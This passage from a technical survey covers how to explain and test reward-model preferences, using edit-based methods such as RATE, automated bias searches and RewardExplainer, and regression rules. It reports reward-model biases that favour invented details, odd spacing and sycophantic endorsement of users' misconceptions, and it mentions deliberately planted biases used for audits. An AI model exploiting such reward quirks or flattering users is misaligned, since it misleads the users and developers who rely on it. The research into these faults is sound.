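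Unlike changes in score, flips have the advantage of not depending on the scale of the scores. Doubling all of a model's scores doubles both the effect of each edit and the gap between the two responses, so the same edits flip the preference. But the label "semifactual" covers an edit with no effect, an edit that nearly flipped the preference, and an edit that moved the score the wrong way. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this last case as a limitation. Measuring the change in score as well distinguishes the three cases.

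A more serious objection is that reward models also react to edits that should not matter. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the prompt and both responses in RewardBench pairs. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 5 percentage points on chat and by almost 12 on safety, so at least that share of its preferences must have reversed. When a preference reverses after a politeness edit, the cause may therefore be the change in wording rather than the change in politeness.

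Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that the effect of a controlled edit can be misleading without a baseline. They gave 919 medical questions to the language model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed its answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the words. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method doesn't erase every effect, since it still detected gender bias in a task that matched biographies to occupations.

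The random rewrites in the table are a rough version of this baseline, though many of them changed the meaning. On two of the three datasets, they flipped the winner about as often as the attribute rewrites did, so one flip of a winning response is weak evidence about the attribute on its label. The ranking of attributes is better evidence, because a general sensitivity to rewriting should affect all 15 of them. Even the ranking is less clear than it could be, though, because GPT-4o was instructed to make the winner a worse response than the loser overall, and a rewrite labelled "clarity" might have made it worse in other ways.

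He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, used a stricter test, in which adding an attribute to the loser must raise its score and removing it from the winner must lower its score. They had GPT-4o choose three of the 15 attributes for each pair, and only 19 to 23% of its choices passed both parts of the test. This is one reason to search for attributes rather than fix them in advance. The result is evidence against broad labels chosen by reading the pair, but it is less informative about attributes chosen because their rewrites had flipped the preference.

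### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues estimate how much an attribute changes a reward model's scores on average over many responses. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), accounts for the unintended changes that rewriters introduce. For example, GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change only the sentiment.

Take a set of responses, some with the attribute ($w=1$) and some without it ($w=0$). The naive estimate is the difference between the two groups' average scores:

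$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{w_i=1}R(y_i)-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{w_i=0}R(y_i).$$

The single-rewrite estimate has the language model switch the attribute in each response $y$, giving $y'$, and compares $y'$ with $y$. RATE has the language model switch the attribute back, giving $y''$, and compares $y''$ with $y'$, so the original response is not part of the comparison.

| Response | Single rewrite | Double rewrite (RATE) |
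|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | $R(y)-R(y')$ | $R(y'')-R(y')$ |
| Lacks the attribute | $R(y')-R(y)$ | $R(y')-R(y'')$ |

Averaging over the responses that have the attribute gives the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), and averaging over those that lack it gives the effect on the untreated (ATU). The average treatment effect (ATE) weights the two by the size of each group:

$$\text{ATE}=\frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}\,\text{ATT}+\frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}\,\text{ATU}.$$

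If the attribute is headings, the ATT is what headings add to responses that already have them, and the ATU is what they would add to responses without them. The two can differ a lot because writers tend to use headings where they help. Jiang and colleagues' results hint at a similar asymmetry. The attributes that, when edited, most often made a winning response lose were a poor guide to those that most often made a losing response win, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.49.

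Reber and colleagues illustrate the method with an attribute that should not matter: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel, in 30% of the words. The table shows a reward model's scores for two of the reviews.

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
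| Starts with a consonant, has no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The first review began with "It". GPT-4o's first rewrite removed that word, so the review began with "Great", and also fixed the typos. The second rewrite restored "It" but not the typos. The single-rewrite difference, between the original and the first rewrite, is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest a large penalty for starting with a vowel. The double-rewrite difference, between the second rewrite and the first, is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. For the second review, the single-rewrite difference is 0 and the double-rewrite difference is −0.1. On these two reviews alone, the naive estimate of the average effect would be −2.4, the single-rewrite estimate −1.0 and the RATE estimate −0.05.

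GPT-4o also changed "my girlfriend" in the second review to "an ex-girlfriend", and then to "my ex-girlfriend". It wasn't asked to make this change, but the error is in both rewrites, so it cancels too.

### Why the errors cancel

The proof divides the attributes of a response into the target $W$, the attributes $Z$ that rewriting never touches, such as the topic, and the attributes $\xi$ that it may change by accident, such as spelling. It then makes two assumptions. One is that the accidental attributes of a rewrite are a random draw from a single distribution, whichever way the rewriter switched the target. The other is that the score is a sum in which the accidental attributes have a separate term:

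$$R=R_{W,Z}+R_{\xi}.$$

For a response that has the attribute, the expected difference between the two rewrites is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(y'')-R(y')]=\big(R_{W,Z}(1,z)+\mathbb{E}R_\xi\big)-\big(R_{W,Z}(0,z)+\mathbb{E}R_\xi\big)=R_{W,Z}(1,z)-R_{W,Z}(0,z).$$

The last expression is the change in score that a perfect edit would produce. By the theorem, RATE's estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased if the scores are bounded and the responses are a random sample containing both kinds. Their typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many responses.

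By the same algebra, using only one rewrite leaves the original's accidental attributes, $\xi_0$, in the comparison. The error for a response with the attribute is $R_\xi(\xi_0)-\mathbb{E}R_\xi$, and for a response without it the error has the opposite sign. If the two groups are the same size and their accidental attributes are distributed alike, the errors cancel in the ATE and one rewrite is enough. They don't cancel when one group has more typos than the other, and that kind of imbalance is why an experiment was needed.

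### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with different numbers of typos. As the number of typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

The second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model. The classifier rates how positive a film review is, so the review's length should have little or no effect. The test varied the share of positive reviews that were long, from half to all. The naive estimate of length's effect closely tracked that share. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate didn't move.

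The true effect in both tests was close to zero, so an estimator that always returned zero would have passed them. The typo test also suits RATE especially well, because GPT-4o fixes typos in either direction, as the theory requires. A third test used ArmoRM and about 5,000 HelpSteer responses, with helpfulness as the attribute. RATE's estimate was positive and stayed roughly constant as Reber and colleagues made helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex too. That rules out the estimator that always returns zero, but nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, so the estimate could be steady and still wrong. The experiments show convincingly that RATE resists misleading correlations in the data, but they don't establish how accurately it measures an effect that exists.

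The choice of method matters for real reward models. For several leading models, naive estimates of the effects of complexity, helpfulness and length were much larger than RATE's, while those for sentiment were smaller. RATE is also fairly cheap to run, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

Double rewriting also produces pairs of texts that people can judge. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for five attributes and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute. The reward models strongly favoured responses with lists, but so did people, and the models went against the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and for vagueness. The edits alone would have shown that the models reward all three attributes, but not that people share the preference for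 lists and mostly don't share the other two.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose that headings add 0.6 to the score of a tidy response but only 0.2 to that of a sloppy one. The score is then no longer a sum with a separate term for tidiness. GPT-4o tidies whatever it rewrites, so RATE would compare tidy texts with tidy texts and estimate the effect as 0.6 for every response. That estimate is correct for text as GPT-4o would have written it but too high for the sloppy originals, and more data would not correct the error.

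A rewriter may also make different mistakes in different directions. Suppose GPT-4o tends to add a summary sentence that raises the score by 0.3 whenever it adds headings, and to delete the summary when it removes them. Each pair of rewrites will then differ in both headings and summary, and RATE will estimate an effect of 0.9 for headings when the true effect is 0.6. Reber and colleagues' samples contain a likely case. One response listed what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do for a student. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed this to "unable to", and ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite undid the change, and the score rose to 0.109. RATE counts the difference of 0.070 as an effect of sentiment, but the rewrite also changed what the response claimed, and probably whether it was true.

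There is some evidence that the direction of an edit matters more generally. He and colleagues had a language model rate plain rewrites from 1 to 10 for how well they made the intended change and left everything else alone. Rewrites that added a behaviour averaged 9.4, and those that removed one averaged 8.0. Additions always started from the lower-scoring response and removals from the higher-scoring one, which might account for part of the difference. When the rewriter first had to find the passages that showed the behaviour, and skipped pairs in which the behaviour did not distinguish the responses, the averages were 9.6 and 9.3.

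Another remedy is to accept imperfect rewrites and correct for them statistically. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) represent each text by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and use it to adjust for unwanted differences. But a good embedding also contains information about the attribute under study, so no two texts match on the embedding while differing in the attribute, which leaves nothing to compare. A cruder embedding avoids this problem but misses some of the unwanted differences. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove the information about the attribute from the embedding before adjusting, which brought their estimates closer to the true effects in simulations.

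### Attributes that cannot change alone

All these remedies require that one attribute can, in principle, change while the others stay the same. That is plausible for headings but doubtful for helpfulness, because an answer becomes less helpful by losing information or by being wrong, vague or off the point. If none of these change, it's hard to see what could make the answer less helpful.

Reber and colleagues define the ideal pair as identical in everything but the target attribute, whereas *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also includes whatever other changes the attribute would cause. The two definitions can give different numbers even for headings. Suppose that deleting A's headings also lowers its length measurement by 0.1. In the weighted-sum model, where length has a weight of 0.8, the edit lowers A's score by 0.60 for formatting and 0.08 for length. The effect of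 the headings is 0.60 if the rewriter has to make up the lost words and 0.68 if not. A developer checking for a bias towards formatting needs the first number, while one deciding whether to strip headings from responses needs the second.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, make the second definition exact by generating the texts themselves. They specify which concepts influence which others, change one concept, update everything that depends on it, and have a language model generate the text again with all other inputs fixed. This gives known, nonzero reference effects, which RATE's tests lack. However, the texts are artificial, and the models studied classify documents such as medical descriptions and CVs instead of scoring responses.

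What "helpfulness" means in an edit depends on the wording of the edit instruction. Reber and colleagues observe that asking for a "more helpful" response differs from asking for one that is more helpful because it gives further relevant information. Two researchers could use these instructions on the same reward model, get different effects and both be right. Some texts don't have the attribute being edited. When GPT-4o had to give a sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Yang and colleagues conclude more generally that an attribute has no unique effect until someone specifies the words that will express it. Edit-based explanations are therefore clearest when they name the edit, as in "inserting 'the hell' raised the score".

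### From an average to one pair

Suppose RATE estimates the average effect of headings at 0.3. Headings might add 0.9 to the score of an instruction manual and subtract 0.3 from the score of a condolence letter. The average doesn't show which of these A resembles. The ATT is a little more relevant to A, because A has headings, but it is still an average over every response that has them.

In ten of Reber and colleagues' sampled responses, scored by ArmoRM, the double-rewrite difference for positive sentiment averages about 0.020 but ranges from −0.003 to 0.070. Some of that variation reflects real differences in how much sentiment affects the score. The rest is noise, because the accidental changes in the two rewrites cancel only on average. For any single response, they may raise the first rewrite's score and lower the second's.

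Medical researchers can often estimate only average effects, because they can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. A reward model can score any number of versions of A, but the researcher doesn't have the right version of A without headings. The proof behind RATE applies to each response individually, so a researcher could remove and restore A's headings many times and average the results. Under the same two assumptions, this would give the effect of the headings on A's score.

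Even a precise measurement of an edit's effect on A's score leaves part of the comparison unexplained. Deleting the headings might lower A's score by 0.9, and shortening the text might lower it by 0.7. Together these exceed the 1.2 gap between A and B because headings matter more in a long text. Either edit alone would leave A ahead, so both are semifactuals, but making both could easily flip the preference. Jiang and colleagues' method changes one attribute at a time, so it would not detect this.

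## Open-ended explanations proposed by language models and tested by edits

Jiang and colleagues' list of 15 attributes also limits what their method can find. A rewrite meant to reduce clarity or helpfulness would probably leave the spacing between words alone, so a reward model's preference for odd spacing could go undetected in all 15 tests. Even the preference for "the hell" was found only by accident. A longer list could reveal more preferences, but only ones that somebody had already thought of.

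Some researchers therefore ask a language model to propose the attributes. It reads responses with their scores and suggests, in ordinary words, what the reward model might favour. A language model can easily write a plausible suggestion for almost any pair of texts, so a suggestion is weak evidence until researchers test it by editing responses.

### A search for biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use this approach to look for attributes that a reward model rewards and people would dislike. Asking people about thousands of pairs would be expensive, so a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for them as the judge. Let $y_{+m}$ and $y_{-m}$ be versions of the same response with and without attribute $m$. The two measurements are

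$$R(m)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_{+m})-r(y_{-m})\,],\qquad J(m)=\text{the share of pairs in which the judge prefers } y_{+m},$$

with ties counted as half. The attribute is a bias if $R(m)>0$ and $J(m)<0.5$. A "bias" in this sense is a disagreement between two models, and it reflects on people's values only as far as the judge does.

Wang and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. They ran the search separately on 20 topics because a reward model may give higher scores for an attribute, such as a list, only on some kinds of prompt. Six open language models answered prompts on each topic. Another language model compared the answers to each prompt and suggested what the highest-scoring ones had in common. The researchers showed this language model reversed scores, so that the highest-scoring answers looked like the worst, which encouraged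 it to describe their faults.

This produced 64 candidate attributes per topic, which went through five rounds of selection. In each round, a rewriter added every candidate to a few dozen responses. The search dropped the candidates that raised the reward least and those the judge liked most, and a language model wrote four variations on each remaining candidate. When Wang and colleagues spread the same total of 320 candidates over five rounds, three rounds or one, five rounds gave the best results. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence.

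Wang and colleagues tested the remaining candidates more strictly on new prompts, using three rewriters from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) in case the reward model favored some quirk of one rewriter. After a manual check for duplicates and harmless attributes, 17 candidates from 7 topics remained, which they tested on a last set of unseen prompts. For each candidate, they sorted the three rewriters' p-values, $p_1<p_2<p_3$, and used $2p_2$, which is small only if at least two rewriters show the effect. They multiplied this by 17 to allow for chance successes among the 17 tests, and required the result to be below 0.01. Ten of the 17 candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge.

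The table shows four of the 17, with one figure for each rewriter.

| Attribute | Effect on reward | Judge's win rate | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Yes |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Yes |
| Encouraging a conspiracy believer to gather evidence | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | Yes |
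| Long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | No |

The last row shows why one rewriter is not enough. One rewriter produced a very large effect, 6.37, but the other two barely reproduced it, so most of it must come from other changes the first rewriter made. That rewriter appears to be GPT-5 mini, the only one used during the search, and it gave the largest effect for 12 of the 17 candidates. A search that selects candidates by their effect with one rewriter will tend to select for the other changes that rewriter makes as well.

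The attribute in the third row passed only because the test treats the reward model and the judge separately, so different pairs of rewriters can supply the two results. The reward model favoured this attribute while the judge disfavoured it with only one rewriter, the first. The same is true of one other candidate among the ten, so eight clearly meet the full definition with at least two rewriters.

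To save money, Wang and colleagues usually compared each rewrite with the untouched original. This single-rewrite design gave Reber and colleagues misleading estimates when the rewriter also fixed typos. Wang and colleagues did instruct the rewriters to leave mistakes alone. To check whether they had, one language model guessed the changed attribute from an original and its rewrite, and another rated the guess as essentially correct in 93% of cases. Unwanted changes can be common without such precautions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) search in a similar way for hidden influences on language models' hiring, loan and admissions decisions. They discarded 42% of their candidate influences because the edits seemed to change something else as well.

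*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a laxer test, which accepts many more candidate biases. It adds a candidate attribute to the worse response in each pair and accepts the candidate if a pairwise judge's error rate rises at all. An edit with no real effect would raise the error rate about half the time, so some of the 14 to 48 biases reported for each judge are probably chance results. The check on length is also less reassuring than Lai and colleagues suggest. The edits raised one Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it fell to 27.9% when they cut the edited responses back to their original length. The cut may have removed some of the biased passages along with the extra words, so length need not account for all of the difference.

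### Triple spaces and invented details

Triple spacing is the most surprising result, and no one would have thought to test it. The search reached it by accident, on prompts asking for opinions about politics. One sampled response contained a typo, which led to the candidate "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". Typos lowered the reward by 0.40, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it even more. The search then tried extra spacing, which raised the reward by 0.91, and went on to triple spaces.

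On the unseen prompts, triple spaces raised the reward by about 1.2, as much as the gap between A and B in the running example. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with triple spaces should beat an otherwise identical one about three times in four. But the judge preferred the wider spacing only 2% of the time. The edit isolates the effect of spacing unusually well because the words stay the same.

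However, the reward model does not favor triple spaces on every topic. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on all 20 topics and found effects ranging from +2.37, for people seeking support for a conspiracy theory, to −3.68, for workplace emails. The effect was clearly positive on 11 topics and clearly negative on 7. Nobody knows what the reward model responds to here.

Descriptions can also be too narrow. On prompts about events that never happened, the search found that the reward model favoured a short quotation attributed to a named official or agency. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general preference and wrote their own attribute, which asked for specific invented details that were subtly false. This attribute raised the reward by 2.52, about twice as much as the quotation, and had a judge win rate of 0.156. The quotation did raise scores, but apparently as one instance of this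 broader preference.

The reward model may give low scores to bare refusals in general, so that adding almost any relevant sentence would raise the score. Many of the original responses were bare refusals, such as a single sentence saying that the model could not verify the claim. Adding an invented quotation makes such a response false, but also makes it look more like an answer. Other biases among the ten also involved additions to short refusals, including a suggestion to see a mental health professional and a list of mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. Adding a true and harmless sentence of the same length would test this explanation, much like the paraphrase baseline that Yang and colleagues recommend.

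### How much a search misses

The number of biases a search finds does not show how many it missed. One way to find out is to plant a known bias and see whether the search recovers it. Wang and colleagues planted three: a preference for openings such as "Sure", for section headers and for lists. They added a fixed bonus to the score of any response with a planted attribute, subtracted the same amount from the scores that stood in for the judge's, and added random noise to both sets of scores.

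The first step of the search often proposed the right attribute even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues conclude only that the language model does not rely strictly on differences between high-scoring and low-scoring responses. All three attributes are well-known suspected biases, and a language model might well name them without looking at the scores. The share of responses that had the attribute mattered more than the relative size of the bonus. The search did best when the attribute was neither rare nor nearly universal, though with only ten trials per setting the estimates are rough. The search needs later rounds of variation to find a preference for something that hardly any response contains, such as triple spacing, and the planted-bias test did not cover those rounds.

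To test their whole procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 3 secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants without mentioning it. The procedure detected 85% of these biases and correctly identified the direction of each one it detected. The six misses came from a step that discards any influence the model openly cites as a reason, not from the edits. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure cannot test a bias that the proposing model never suggests.

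A high recovery rate for a few planted biases is a poor guide to how many natural ones a search would find, because planted biases may be easier or harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) had an auditing agent look for biases that researchers had deliberately trained into medical language models. The agent's success depended on both the bias and the model. Tools for looking inside the model helped with racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to recover.

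### Training a model to explain single comparisons

The search describes a reward model's tendencies across a whole topic and must be rerun for each new topic. RewardExplainer (He et al.) trains a language model to explain individual comparisons directly. This explainer reads a prompt and two responses, is told which response the reward model scored higher, and writes short descriptions, called mechanisms, of behaviours that might explain the difference in score.

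Each mechanism $m$ faces the add-and-remove test that most choices from Jiang and colleagues' list failed. With $y^L$ for the lower-scoring response and $y^H$ for the higher-scoring one, it passes if

$$r(y^L_{+m})-r(y^L)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(y^H_{-m})-r(y^H)<0.$$

One example asks for the solution of $2v-24+26=0$, which is $v=-1$. The winning response works through the problem in steps, gets $v=24$ and scores 4.81. The losing response states only $v=4$ and scores 2.39. The explainer proposed that the winner "provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process". Adding steps to the loser raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the winner lowered its score by 3.59, so the explanation passed the test. The explanation is revealing because both answers are wrong and the reward model favoured the one that showed its working.

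He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate about 4,800 sets of mechanisms written by GPT-4o. They then had it write several sets for each of 4,000 new comparisons and tested every mechanism with both edits. They trained it again using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, to raise the probability of mechanisms that had passed and lower the probability of those that had failed.

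The table gives the results for FsfairX, a Llama-based reward model, on 300 comparisons that the explainer had not seen. The first row shows the fixed list again, and the last two show a small explainer with 4 billion parameters.

| Source of the explanations | Passed adding | Passed removing | Passed both | Preference prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of 15 attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% | 74% |
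| GPT-4o, free to write its own | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% |
| Explainer after imitation only | 45% | 42% | 32% | 74% |
| Explainer after training on edits | 65% | 59% | 48% | 92% |

Allowing explanations outside the fixed list accounts for 15 points of the improvement in the rate of passing both edits. A much smaller model trained on the results of edits then scores another 12 or 13 points higher than GPT-4o. These results are for the most favourable of three reward models. On the other two, the same small model reached 41% and 43%, compared with 35% and 38% for GPT-4o.

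### What the explainer learned

More than half of the trained explainer's mechanisms still fail for each reward model. A user who reads three mechanisms for a comparison can expect one or two to be wrong, or at least unconfirmed, and would have to run the edits to find out which.

Useless mechanisms should pass both edits about 25% of the time, because an edit with no real effect would move the score in the right direction about half the time. The fixed list had a lower pass rate than this, most likely because some of its mechanisms were never tested by edits. The procedure skips any mechanism that does not distinguish the two responses, and these presumably count as failures.

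If so, the explainer could raise its pass rate by describing real differences between the two responses, without learning anything about the reward model. The last column suggests that this is much of what happened. In the "preference prediction" test, the explainer already knows which response won. A language model is given the explainer's proposed mechanism and the two responses, and picks the response that fits the description better. A mechanism that described an irrelevant feature found only in the winner would therefore pass. The rise from 75% to 92% shows that the trained explainer describes the winner more distinctively than GPT-4o does, but it is little evidence of what moved the score.

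A rough calculation suggests that most of the gain came from describing the comparison correctly and only a little from knowing what the reward model responds to. The calculation assumes that every mechanism that passed both edits also pointed to the right response. On that assumption, the share of mechanisms pointing to the right response that also passed both edits was 36 out of 75 (48%) for GPT-4o and 48 out of 92 (53%) for the trained explainer.

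The explainer was also trained on nearly the same test used to evaluate it. The evaluation used new comparisons and a different rewriter for the edits, so the explainer had not memorised the answers, and passing on a new pair is real evidence for a proposed mechanism. But the training rewards any behaviour that reliably moves the score. A reward model may score almost any response higher if it has clearer structure or more explanation, so the explainer could learn to cite these features whenever the preferred response has them, even when something else decided the comparison.

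### Using the explanations to repair a reward model

If the mechanisms are real faults, training against them should improve the reward model. He and colleagues looked for mechanisms that passed both edits on pairs where the reward model disagreed with human annotators. They found six for one reward model, including padding, polished, expert-sounding language, repeating the user's details back and adding precise statements of confidence. GPT-4o then wrote each mechanism into responses that people had rejected, without improving their substance. The reward models trained on several hundred pairs containing these responses, mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs.

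Any extra training might help, so each reward model has a control version trained on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench, which test bad responses that look good on the surface, and on JudgeBench, which measures general ability.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
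| | Control | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Targeted | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Control | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Targeted | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Control | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Targeted | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, the control alone produced 60 to 70% of the improvement. The targeted pairs added more on JudgeBiasBench, about 5 points over the control for FsfairX and 4 for RM-Mistral, but almost nothing for Skywork, which was initially the strongest model. The comparison with the control shows that the amount of data doesn't explain all of the improvement. It doesn't show that the explainer picked the right faults, because pairs built around GPT-4o's own guesses about common biases might have worked equally well.

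A better benchmark score may not lead to a better language model either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can push training towards another, and proves that standard benchmarks cannot reliably detect this. These benchmarks score a fixed set of responses, but a reward model's effect also depends on which responses the language model being trained tends to write. This dependence can also make a bias harmless. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may never learn to exploit some of the biases they found, because it would hardly ever produce such text.

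### From the direction of an effect to its size

Both edits test only the direction of a change, so a rise of 0.01 counts as much as a rise of 5. In another of He and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs. The winning response, that a laptop has no legs, scores 3.61. The losing response, that it has four, scores −3.13, a gap of 6.73. All three proposed mechanisms passed.

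| Mechanism | Added to the loser | Removed from the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what the object is before answering | +1.46 | −2.29 |
| Clarifies the context to avoid misunderstanding | +5.56 | −0.33 |
| Describes the object's physical structure | +5.73 | −0.69 |

Adding a description of the laptop's structure to the losing response accounts for 85% of the gap, while removing it from the winning response accounts for 10%. The effects of the three additions sum to almost twice the gap and those of the three removals to about half of it, so neither set can be read as shares of the gap. The mechanisms overlap and probably share a cause that is not among the three. An accurate description of a laptop would tend to contradict the losing response's claim that it has four legs, so adding the description may also correct that mistake. The winning response is still correct without its description,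 which would explain why its score hardly falls.

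## The view that an explanation is a readable rule that predicts the verdicts

The three mechanisms proposed for the laptop question describe one comparison, and testing them took six edits. A developer who wants to know what a reward model favours across a hundred thousand comparisons needs a shorter explanation. This could be a rule in ordinary words, such as "the response that accepts the user's premise wins". We can test the rule by counting how often it picks the same winner as the reward model on pairs that weren't used to write it.

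Explanations of this kind have several advantages. People can read a rule and object to it without access to the network, and two companies can compare the rules for their reward models even if the networks have nothing in common. Nobody has to rewrite a response, so there is no risk of off-target changes. Testing on new pairs exposes a rule that merely sounds right, because it will pick the wrong winners. Since training uses only the scores, a rule that predicted nearly all the verdicts would give developers a fair idea of where training was heading, however the network computed the scores.

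### Regressing choices on attribute differences

The simplest such rule is a logistic regression. For each pair, let $x_i$ be the amount of attribute $i$ in response A minus the amount in response B. The regression assumes

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big),$$

and fitting it means finding the coefficients $\beta_i$ under which the recorded choices are most probable. The formula looks like the weighted sums inside ArmoRM and SARM, but their weights are parts of the network, whereas a regression coefficient is an estimate from outside. The regression describes a reward model if the reward model picked the winners, and the preference data if annotators did.

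Like the weights in a weighted sum, each coefficient multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_i}$ per unit if the other attributes in the regression stay the same. A coefficient of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.65, which raises A's chance of being preferred from 50% to 62%, but from 90% to only 94%. The coefficient also absorbs the effect of any correlated attribute that the researcher left out.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used a regression like this to test whether people's choices encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpful half of HH-RLHF on 23 attributes, scoring each attribute +1, 0 or −1. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No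 single attribute changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive attributes, though truthfulness also helped.

The regression on the 23 attributes explains only the data, not the reward model. Two predictors with these accuracies could be right about different pairs, and might agree with each other on as few as 43% of them. Sharma and colleagues therefore separately tested the reward model used in training Claude 2, on a set of 266 misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive endorsement of the user's mistake to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the endorsement 45% of the time.

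A single coefficient can also combine behaviors that a reader would want to distinguish. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The rule "agreeing with the user wins" therefore describes such data fairly, but it is a poor way to judge whether anything is wrong with them.

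### Rules that vary between domains

Sharma and colleagues chose their attributes in advance. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read batches of response pairs with known winners and propose attributes. The model then removed near-duplicates, wrote definitions, and marked which response in each pair did better on each relevant attribute. An attribute counts as shared if it was proposed in at least half of the domains, and the rest are domain-specific.

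The regression gives each domain $d$ its own weights, $\beta^{(d)}=b+s^{(d)}$, where $b$ holds the shared weights and $s^{(d)}$ the domain's departures from them. Writing $\ell$ for the logistic loss and $y$ for the winner, the fit minimises

$$\sum_d\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(y_i,(b+s^{(d)})^{\top}x_i\big)+\alpha\,\ell\big(y_i,b^{\top}x_i\big)\Big]+\lambda_b\|b\|_1+\lambda_s\sum_d\|s^{(d)}\|_1 .$$

The term with α makes the shared weights predict well by themselves, so that the rule may also work in a domain it was not fitted on. The last two terms push weights to exactly zero, which keeps the rule short.

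Each of the eight domains has 800 pairs. Five domains come from Reddit (general questions, travel, food, legal advice, and book and film recommendations), one from Stack Overflow, and two from the preference datasets PKU, which concerns safety, and UltraFeedback. Calderon and colleagues fitted the same kind of rule to human choices, to the reward models Skywork and QRM, and to nine language-model judges. The table shows the percentage of verdicts predicted correctly. The last column gives the results for a simpler regression that uses only the shared attributes, with the same weights everywhere.

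| Source of the verdicts | Domains seen in training | A new domain | Shared attributes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 65.5 | 62.9 | 62.3 |
| QRM | 69.6 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Skywork | 69.7 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| Nine judges | 78.2–85.0 | 78.1–83.4 | 77.9–84.3 |

The first row explains data, and the others explain models. This approach works best for comparing rules. Accuracy and factuality were among the top attributes for GPT-4o as a judge but had no weight in the rule for human choices, which favoured clarity, authority and confidence. "Human" is a loose label here, since most of these choices are upvotes on web forums and the UltraFeedback ones came from GPT-4.

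A language model labelling which response is clearer may favour the one it prefers overall. The attribute labels would then already contain part of a language model's verdict, which could explain why the judges are easier to predict than the reward models. Six people checked a sample of the labels, and 85% of the time Gemini's were at least as close to the majority as a human annotator's. That is reassuring about the labels' quality, but it doesn't rule out this bias, because people's labels could have it too.

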